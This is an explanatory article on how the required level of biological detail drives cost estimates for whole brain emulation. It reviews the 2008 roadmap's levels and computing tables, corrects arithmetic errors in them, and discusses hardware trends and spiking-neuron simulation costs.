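# How the required level of biological detail drives estimates of the cost of brain emulation

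## What a brain emulation must contain, and how its cost is calculated

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes, so that the model behaves as the brain would. The usual plan is to scan a preserved brain under a microscope, reconstruct its wiring from the images, and run the reconstruction as software. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. The size of the computer needed depends heavily on how much biological detail the software must include, and nobody knows how much that is.

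*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, gave the estimates that later authors still start from. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the roadmap's range for a human brain at 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is more than a thousand times the low estimate but several hundred billion times less than the high one.

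### Neurons, synapses and their chemistry

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre, the axon, towards other neurons. At junctions called synapses, the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. A neuron receives most of this input on branches called dendrites. Ion channels are protein pores in the cell's membrane. Their opening and closing controls the flow of charged atoms that produces the voltage changes, including the spike.

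Slower processes adjust this machinery. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often many at once. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 in 2008, and the list was still growing. Gene expression, in which a cell reads its genes to make proteins, including those in channels and synapses, takes minutes to hours.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with some 69 billion in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and fewer than a billion elsewhere. Synapse counts are much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The most precise count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet. Sandberg and Bostrom used round numbers of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, the latter at the top of the whole-brain range. That choice could inflate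 an estimate tenfold, which is small compared with the fifteen orders of magnitude that the estimates span.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation with a little mathematics. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of the brain at time t. Its next state follows from its present state and its inputs I by some rule f, and its visible output O follows from its state by another rule g:

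x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the variables. The outputs then match because of the model's inner workings rather than a cleverly chosen G.

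Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that produced it. The model would therefore probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the writer never recorded. An emulation would contain any physical trace of the event that remained in the writer's brain.

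Taken literally, the definition is too strict. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original, and as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation then behaves as the original brain might have, though not necessarily as it did.

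The definition also leaves open which inner workings an emulation must copy. Software that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its transistors. Researchers disagree about which details a brain emulation can ignore, even within a single project. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires a "minimal brain emulation" to have nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect at which synapses), a diversity of cell types, timing fine enough for spikes, and at least point neurons, which have no shape and simply add up their inputs. Schons's companion for lay readers, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, requires more of a faithful emulation: neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators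 and a virtual body. Moving from point neurons to compartments alone raises Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of computing power by four orders of magnitude.

### The ladder of levels

Sandberg and Bostrom organised these choices by adapting a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop. The scale has eleven levels of detail, from coarse to fine. From level 4 on, each level generally includes what the previous one represents and adds finer detail.

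| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses |
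| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in separate parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each part |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The forms that assembled proteins take |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
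| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position and random motion of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Most of the serious debate is about levels 4 to 7. Level 4 leaves out the neuron's shape and can represent the neuron as a single number, its voltage, which rises with input, leaks away over time and resets after a spike. Each synapse has a strength and perhaps a few more state variables, which are numbers the program must store and keep updating.

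Level 5 adds back each neuron's shape by dividing the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and joining them like segments of an electrical cable. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 compartments per neuron. The shape matters because inputs that arrive on the same branch of a dendrite can interact before they reach the cell body, so parts of one neuron act somewhat like a small network.

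At level 6, the model also tracks about 100 kinds of small molecule in every compartment. Level 7 raises that to about 1,000 kinds of molecule, including proteins, and adds gene expression. Much of the argument for these two levels is based on plasticity, the change in synapses with activity that neuroscientists think underlies learning. Plasticity involves around 200 chemical species, but many of them may be redundant, backing up a few core functions that a much shorter description could capture.

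More detailed models require less theory of the mind but more computing. A level 2 model would run on modest hardware, but its builder would need to understand what each brain area computes, which nobody yet does. A level 10 model would need little theory but an enormous amount of computing. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The roadmap lists only thirteen participants besides Sandberg and Bostrom, so the poll reflects what a small, interested group found plausible in 2007.

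### Where the detail can stop

An emulation that leaves out molecules can work only if individual molecules do not matter to what happens at larger scales, a condition physicists call scale separation. It holds in a laser, where an accurate model can follow the growth and decay of whole patterns of light without following the atoms that emit them, and in a digital computer, whose logic an engineer can predict without tracking the currents. It fails in a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep altering large ones, so a prediction of the large-scale flow has to include the small scales too.

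Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such cut-off somewhere between the atom and the whole organ. They suggest several places where it might lie. For example, a simple rule for how a synapse changes strength might replace the chemistry inside it, or average concentrations might replace individual molecules. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists, because any model that omitted the smallest parts would drift away from the real causes of the brain's behaviour. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This gives some ground for worry, but it shows only that single neurons can matter, which every model from level 4 down already allows for.

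The adequate emulation that needs the least computation works at the coarsest level where scale separation holds. However, *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) argues that a physical system has no single correct level of description, and that a model can only be judged adequate or inadequate for a particular purpose. For example, modellers can merge thousands of compartments into far fewer, but the error grows gradually as they do, and there is no established rule for when to stop. If every level of detail behaves like this, the required level is undefined until someone specifies what the emulation is for and how much error is tolerable.

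### What counts as success

The least demanding purpose Sandberg and Bostrom list for an emulation is to produce activity typical of the species, such as the rhythms of deep sleep or waking. A more ambitious one is to show the full range of human behaviour and learn as humans do. An individual emulation must also resemble one particular brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills intact. Sandberg and Bostrom also list holding down a human job, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original, but they leave these aside as too poorly understood to analyse.

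The biological detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. A modeller who wanted a few seconds of realistic sleep rhythms could perhaps hold every synapse at a fixed strength. A person emulated that way would be badly confused and unable to retain anything new, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom liken to anterograde amnesia. Both scenarios for which Zanichelli and colleagues calculate costs omit long-term plasticity, so their figures are for a brain that cannot form new memories.

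Preserving an individual's existing memories depends heavily on the scan, because the wiring and synaptic strengths have to come from that person's brain, whereas a generic emulation could use averages. Some of this information is hard to detect. For example, "silent" synapses lack one type of receptor until stimulation activates them, but they look like other synapses under an electron microscope. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual, while other participants argued for level 5.

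Emulating lifelong learning requires still more detail, because dendrites grow and withdraw branches over months and lasting changes in synapses depend on gene expression. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore the birth of new neurons. They list as unknown whether an emulation meant to run for decades must simulate the network of genes or could use a formula for its effects.

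### From detail to cost

Once a modeller has picked a level, a simple product gives the running cost:

FLOP/s = number of entities × operations per update × updates per second

The entities are whatever the model tracks separately, such as synapses, compartments or concentrations. Both ends of the 2008 range come from this formula. At level 3 there are 10^13 connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second, for a total of 10^15 operations per second. At level 9 there are 10^21 molecular state variables, each needing 1,000 operations a million times a second, for a total of 10^30. Of the fifteen orders of magnitude between the two estimates, eight come from more entities, three from more operations per update and four from shorter time steps.

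Biology limits how long a simulation's time step can be. Capturing the exact timing of spikes requires a resolution of about a millisecond or slightly less, and ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond. Linssen and Koene note that halving the time step typically doubles the computation.

The formula describes time-driven simulation, in which the program updates every element at every time step. An event-driven program updates an element only when a spike reaches it. A synapse that receives one spike a second then needs one update a second, instead of the 10,000 required with a fixed step of a tenth of a millisecond. Because synapses account for most of the computation, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the total to fall by a few orders of magnitude. The neurons themselves may need as many updates as before, since a neuron with 10,000 such synapses receives 10,000 spikes a second.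 Detailed models of ion channels benefit less, because their voltages change continuously between spikes.

All these figures assume that the emulation runs in real time; one running ten times slower would need a tenth of the power. They leave out the simulated body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom judge to need comparatively little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude the work of fitting the model to data beforehand, which could matter more, since they found no reliable way to estimate that work.

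The memory requirement is calculated separately, as the number of entities times the bytes each one needs. At level 4, 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each need 8,000 terabytes, somewhat more than the 5,400 terabytes of fast memory in El Capitan. Memory needs don't depend on the time step, so they grow more slowly than FLOP/s as the level of detail increases. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold. For mammal-sized models, Zanichelli and colleagues now regard memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main hardware bottleneck, so a machine with enough peak FLOP/s may still run the emulation too slowly.

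Each brain needs to be scanned only once, and the cost of scanning rises with the cube of the resolution. Imaging a whole human brain in cubes 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across would yield 128 to 180 exabytes of data, an exabyte being a million terabytes. Using 10-nanometre cubes would yield 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Sharper images alone will not provide the data needed for the more detailed levels of emulation, because electron microscopy, the standard method, shows the shapes and contacts of cells but very little of which molecules they contain.

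## The 2008 table of computing needs, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom applied the formula for computing needs to a human brain at levels 3 to 10, and put question marks in place of the processing needs for levels 1 and 2. These are their uncorrected figures from 2008.

| Level | Entities | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
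| 4 Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 state variables each | 1,000 "per ms" per compartment | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 100 small molecules | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 Proteome | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 molecules | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 States of protein complexes | 10^20 (ten states of each) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
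| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10^21 (100 states or locations of each) | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* calls the entries in its table "quite debatable". Some rest on debatable biology, and a few contain arithmetic errors, one of which reappears in a 2025 report.

### What causes each jump

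The population model at level 3 tracks only the average activity of 100 million groups of neurons, so a hundred updates a second are enough. A spiking model has a hundred times as many connections because it represents every synapse. It must also update them every millisecond to preserve the timing of spikes, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow ten operations per synapse instead of one. The synapses account for nearly all of the computation, since the 10^11 neurons themselves would need only 10^15 FLOP/s at the same ten operations per millisecond.

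Sandberg and Bostrom assume about as many compartments as synapses, so dividing neurons into compartments adds no entities to the simulation. The extra computation comes from simulating each compartment with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a 1952 description of how ion channels open and close with voltage. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that these equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, compared with 5 for the simplest spiking neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom rounded the 1,200 to 1,000 and shortened the time step to a tenth of a millisecond to track the ion channels.

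The computing estimate rises a thousandfold from electrophysiology to small molecules for two reasons. First, the model now tracks 100 kinds of molecule in every compartment, and each kind needs 1,000 operations, as many as level 5 allows for a whole compartment. Second, the number of compartments rises from 10^15 to 10^16, which the table doesn't explain. Sandberg and Bostrom may have carried the wrong number down from level 5, where 10^16 is the number of state variables. Levels 6 to 9 all start from 10^16 compartments, so using 10^15 would make each of their computing estimates ten times lower.

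The table's figure of 1,000 operations per molecule is also high compared with level 5, where each compartment has ten state variables and 1,000 operations, or 100 per variable. Using 100 operations per molecule would cut the estimate by another factor of ten, though the right number depends on how many reactions each molecule takes part in.

Adding biological detail to a brain model can raise its computing needs as much as moving from a mouse brain to a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse's synapse count at 0.1% of a human's and assume that computing needs scale with that count. By their figures, a mouse brain modelled with its small molecules would need 10^22 FLOP/s, the same as a human brain modelled without them.

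Proteins add only a factor of ten, because the model goes from 100 kinds of molecule to 1,000. The 1,000 is a round number, and elsewhere Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that up to 35,000 types of protein could be directly involved in signalling. On the other hand, the model updates everything at this level 10,000 times a second, even slow processes such as gene expression. Level 8 adds another factor of ten by giving each protein ten possible states.

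The estimate rises a thousandfold at level 9, the distribution of complexes, to 10^30. Tracking 100 states or locations instead of ten states accounts for a factor of ten, and shortening the time step to a microsecond accounts for a factor of 100. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a model of individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than a tenth of a millisecond. A microsecond is 100 times shorter, so choosing a different step within that range could move the estimate up to tenfold in either direction.

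Modelling single molecules, at level 10, takes 10^13 times as much computing power as level 9, mostly because the time step is a billion times shorter, at a millionth of a billionth of a second. The molecules are also 10,000 times as numerous as the entities at level 9. From level 3 to level 10, the computing power needed rises by 28 orders of magnitude, of which the time step contributes thirteen, the number of entities twelve and the operations per update three.

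Memory rises by only about seven orders of magnitude between levels 3 and 9. It barely changes between the spiking and electrophysiology rows, partly because the electrophysiology row omits the memory needed to record connections. The spiking row allots four of its eight bytes per synapse to this. The electrophysiology row includes only one byte per state variable, although Sandberg and Bostrom say that each compartment must store a list of its neighbours. The omission hardly matters, because adding a few bytes per compartment would raise the total by less than half.

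### Where the arithmetic fails

In the spiking row, ten operations on each of 10^15 synapses, 1,000 times a second, make 10^19 FLOP/s, not the printed 10^18. The printed figure would be right if each synapse needed only one operation per update, which is how one of the older estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix reaches 10^18.

The units in the electrophysiology row are inconsistent. It allows 1,000 operations "per ms" for each compartment. Taken literally, this is 10^18 operations per millisecond for the whole brain, or 10^21 per second. The printed 10^22 follows only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations per time step, with ten steps per millisecond. Izhikevich's estimate covers the whole millisecond, so the consistent figure is 10^21.

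A row in the appendix instead gives a figure that is too low. It also describes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each, and lists a requirement of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 10^15 compartments times 1,200 operations, which covers only one millisecond of simulation. A full second takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) cites the same estimate by Izhikevich as 1.2 million operations per second for each neuron, which confirms that the 1,200 operations are per millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore gave two figures for much the same model that differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and both become about 10^21 FLOP/s when the units are corrected.

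A 2006 simulation described in the same document offers a rough check. It had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses, which took up most of the computing. On hardware with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Running it in real time would have needed about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^15 synapses. Programs seldom reach a machine's nominal speed, so the simulation probably performed fewer operations than this implies. The result rules out 10^18 FLOP/s fairly convincingly but does not distinguish between 10^21 and 10^22.

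These corrections, which give 10^19 for spiking neurons and 10^21 for compartments, reduce the ratio between the two levels from 10,000 to 100. Either model may need more or less computation than this for biological reasons, which later estimates address with better data. But anyone who cites the 2008 table to show that compartments need four orders of magnitude more computation is relying partly on two errors, one that makes the spiking figure too low and one that makes the compartment figure too high.

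The largest error is in the appendix's memory figure for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Each compartment has four changing variables and ten fixed parameters, at one byte each. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments make 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the 10,000 in the main table. Sandberg and Bostrom printed 1.12 × 10^28 bits. That is too high by a factor of exactly 10^11, the number of neurons, so they seem to have multiplied by that number twice.

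Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 10^28 figure as the top of the 2008 range for storage and give 5 × 10^15 bits as the bottom. Both numbers match entries in the appendix, whereas their range for processing matches levels 3 to 9 of the main table. The main table's memory figures for those levels run from 4 × 10^14 to 8 × 10^21 bits, a spread of about seven orders of magnitude rather than twelve. Uncertainty about the level of detail therefore affects memory only about half as much as processing, in orders of magnitude.

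### From levels to dates

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy a large enough computer. In their long price records for commodity computers, FLOP/s per dollar rose tenfold about every 6.4 years. For supercomputers they used a more optimistic 3.7 years. The last column below shows their supercomputer dates recalculated with their own formula, for reasons explained after the table.

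| Level | Enough memory | Enough processing, commodity trend | Enough processing, supercomputer trend as printed | Supercomputer trend, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Population model | 2008 or earlier | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 Metabolome | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7 Proteome | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
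| 8 States of protein complexes | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10 Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

When computing power grows exponentially, enormous differences in computing needs become modest differences in time. The fifteen orders of magnitude between levels 3 and 9 become 55 years on the supercomputer trend and 96 on the commodity trend. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that exact numbers were unnecessary, since a tenfold error shifts a date by only about five years. The argument holds as long as the trend lasts, and it helps explain why the table's rows did not need to multiply out correctly.

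The printed supercomputer dates correspond to a budget of about $100 million, not $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom based them on Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. Their formula gives 2019 for a spiking model with a budget of $100 million. With $1 million, the date is 2026, or 2030 if the model needs 10^19 FLOP/s. The commodity dates do match a budget of $1 million.

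The 2019 forecast failed even for a budget of $100 million. No supercomputer had reached 10^18 FLOP/s by the end of 2018, when *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* described such machines as planned for the early 2020s. They did arrive in that decade, but at a much higher price, typically $600 million according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, a machine like El Capitan supplies about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, while the 2008 formula predicts some seventy times more for 2024. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, performance per dollar improved tenfold about every six and a half years, almost exactly the pace that Sandberg and Bostrom found for commodity computers.

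The miss probably came from treating growth in speed as growth in speed per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom derived the faster rate from the TOP500 list, which gives the speeds of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers but not their prices. Yet they also noted that supercomputers were gaining speed partly by using more processors, and a machine with more processors usually costs more.

Speed has also fallen behind the trend. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the leader's speed in November 2026 as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Tenfold growth every 3.7 years from Roadrunner would have produced about 10^20. The gap is wider lower down the list. Weng (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, counts only five machines above 10^18 and puts the 500th at 2.857 × 10^15. The 2008 formula for the 500th machine implies about 6 × 10^17 by now, about 200 times more.

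Clusters built for AI complicate the comparison because they seldom appear on the list. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s for Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips assembled by the company xAI. That figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers in the TOP500 test. If an emulation could tolerate the lower precision, existing machines are fast enough for the spiking row, at least in theory. Weng reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100s. At the same theoretical speed per chip, all of that capacity would supply about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, barely enough for one brain at the printed figure in the electrophysiology row.

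Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. On the commodity trend, which has held up better, a million dollars will not buy the required 10^22 FLOP/s until 2068, or about 2062 if the requirement is 10^21. A billion-dollar project would have enough computing power in about 2049, or about 2043 at the lower requirement. The conclusion is therefore still defensible, but only for a project with a very large budget and only if the trend continues. According to a 2004 study that they cite, heat would limit massively parallel machines to between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, so the dates for the more detailed levels depend on technology that overcomes this limit.

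### The workshop's range and the published one

The informal poll at the 2007 workshop found a consensus on levels 4 to 6, for which the printed estimates run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. This range spans seven orders of magnitude, less than half the published span of fifteen. Correcting the spiking row to 10^19 and removing the extra compartments from level 6 reduces the span to five.

Fiala, who set level 4 as the minimum for capturing an individual, thought that an emulation would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside the cell contribute to computation. The two participants who suggested elements of levels 8 or 9 for early emulations expected mature ones to run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that the builders of the first emulation may not know which details they can safely omit, so they may have to simulate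 many that later turn out to be unnecessary.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) turned the consensus into a probability distribution. Sandberg's program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it drew the required level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level, and took the computing needs for that level from the 2008 estimates. It also drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases.

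The distribution mostly reflects the guesses that went into it, as Sandberg himself says. There may be another unit error. He describes 10^27 MIPS as roughly the protein level, but one MIPS is a million instructions per second, so his figure equals 10^33 instructions per second, ten million times the 2008 figure for proteins. If only the label is wrong, the hardware dates are unaffected. If the program compared FLOP/s with MIPS, it required computers about a million times too powerful, and the dates could be decades too late.

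The familiar range of 10^15 to 10^30 is wider than the workshop's because it includes levels that few participants favoured. Its lower end is the population model, which does not represent single neurons and so would fail the "minimal brain emulation" test that Zanichelli and colleagues set. Its upper end depends on the last row included, since level 9 gives 10^30 but the next row gives 10^43. The range is best read as the computing needs of a selection of levels, with no probability attached to either end.

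Other authors have chosen very different figures from the same literature. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, recalls using 10^22 to 10^25, the figures printed in the table for levels 5 and 6, in an earlier post "just to be on the safe side". He was responding to an estimate that a computer equivalent to a brain would draw 10 terawatts, which he traced to an assumption of about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. He warned that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want."

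*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites the 2008 roadmap and other work for a range of only 10^15 to 10^17, and adopts 10^16 as a convenient unit for comparing amounts of computing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15, the preferred estimate in a 2020 review by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarises the same review as supporting estimates from 10^15 to 10^21.

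These narrower ranges do not show that anyone has settled what level of detail an emulation needs. Carlsmith asked how much computing would match the brain's abilities, and one of his methods starts from the difficulty of the tasks that brain regions perform. A machine could match those abilities without being an emulation, and so might need far less computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* says explicitly that its unit is not a claim about what would reproduce a human mind.

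Zanichelli and colleagues judged in 2025 that the hardware requirements for emulation itself remain "radically uncertain", mainly because the necessary level of detail is still unknown. They calculate requirements for point neurons and for neurons with five compartments. They don't treat even the five-compartment figure as an upper bound, because it leaves out neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells, and a more realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

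## Spiking point neurons: the cheapest plausible level

A network of point neurons needs the least computation of any model that could meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation. At this level, arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though slowly and with mostly guessed wiring.

### The equation and one update

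The simplest point neuron in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. A single equation governs its voltage u:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

When u reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires and u returns to a reset value. I(t) is the current arriving from the synapses, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance, so R × I is how far the current would eventually push the voltage from its resting value, u_rest. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly the leak and the current change the voltage.

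A computer replaces the continuous change with small steps of length Δt:

u(t + Δt) = u(t) + (Δt/τ) × [−(u(t) − u_rest) + R I(t)]

Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and that a steady input would eventually raise its voltage by 20 millivolts. If the voltage is now −60, the leak contributes −5 and the input +20, a total of 15. A one-millisecond step covers a twentieth of that, so the voltage rises by 0.75 to −59.25. On the 22nd step from −60, the voltage passes −50, and the program records a spike and resets it.

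Each update takes only a few operations. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, based on Izhikevich's 2004 estimates and a 2014 comparison by Skocik and Long. The time step alone could account for that range, since updating the neuron every tenth of a millisecond takes ten times as many operations as updating it every millisecond.

### The cost for a fly, a mouse and a human

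At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons takes between 3.4 × 10^14 and 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which four H100 chips could supply in theory. Simulating the synapses takes thousands of times more, because each neuron has at least a thousand of them and a purely time-driven program updates every one at every step. In Zanichelli and colleagues' lower-bound scenario, each spike produces a current that follows an alpha function, (t/τ_s) × e^(1 − t/τ_s), which rises to a peak at time τ_s after the spike arrives and then fades.

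For a mouse brain, they estimate 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A mouse has roughly 2 × 10^11 synapses, so this is two to five operations per synapse every tenth of a millisecond. The table's computing and memory figures for the fly are the mouse's per-synapse figures multiplied by the fly's 50 million synapses. The GPU counts for mouse and human come from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*. GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, are chips that do many calculations in parallel.

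| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 1 to 2 × 10^12 | under 0.5 gigabytes | 1 GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 2 × 10^11 | 5 to 10 × 10^15 | 1 to 2 terabytes | about 20 GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^19 | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | about 20,000 GPUs |

The human figure equals the one in the corrected spiking row of the 2008 table, partly by coincidence. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed more synapses and more operations per update, but a time step ten times longer. The newer estimate also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, so it can be compared with the advertised speed of AI chips.

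Because synapses account for most of the computation, a modeller can make the neurons more realistic with almost no extra computation. Izhikevich's point neuron has a second variable that tracks recovery after a spike, and it can fire in bursts and other patterns that the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron cannot produce. Simulating it with high accuracy can take a thousand operations per millisecond, but 86 billion of these neurons would still add less than 1% to a total of 10^19 operations per second.

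### Leaving silent synapses alone

Most of the work in a time-driven simulation is wasted. For example, a synapse might receive one spike a second and have a current that decays exponentially with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program multiplies the current by 0.98 at every step, or 10,000 times a second. The current falls below 0.01% of its peak within 50 milliseconds, so about 9,500 of those multiplications have a negligible effect.

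An event-driven program can instead do a single addition for each spike. Currents that fade at the same rate can share one running total per neuron, which the program multiplies by 0.98 at each step. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program looks up that synapse's strength and adds it to the total. For a neuron with 1,000 such synapses, the work falls from 10 million multiplications a second to 10,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, or about 900 times fewer operations.

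The saving shrinks as the network becomes more active. If every synapse received 30 spikes a second, the same neuron would need 30,000 additions, and the saving would fall to 250-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in dense, active networks, the overhead of tracking so many events could cancel much of the saving.

Event-driven updating also changes which simplifications are worth making. Once the synapses need little computation, the neurons can account for most of the arithmetic, and the thousand-operation version of Izhikevich's neuron is no longer a negligible part of the total. Simulating a human brain's worth of these neurons would take 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, far more than the synapses would need at one spike a second.

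Some machines are event-driven by design. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is sixteen times as many neurons as a mouse has, but only about 60% as many synapses.

### Memory and the links between chips

Skipping the silent synapses removes arithmetic, but the program must still fetch every active synapse from memory. Each fetch brings in a few bytes, which the processor uses for one or two operations, and the next synapse it needs may be anywhere in memory.

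Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured how much this matters on LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 list. Their simulation of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The nodes it ran on (separate computers within the machine) have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the simulation used about 1% of the available arithmetic capacity. They found that memory was the main limit on delivering spikes to synapses.

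Communication between nodes is a separate problem, because each spike is a tiny message with many destinations. In the LineShine run, each process (one of about 295,000 copies of the program running in parallel) had to send messages to an average of 19,000 others, and the messages averaged 357 bytes. Network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending these messages one at a time would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

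Feng and colleagues got around this by using the time spikes take to travel along axons, which averaged 76 time steps in their model. During that delay, the program can bundle messages going the same way and send them while other calculations are running, as long as each spike takes effect at the right step. The whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than it did with standard communication routines.

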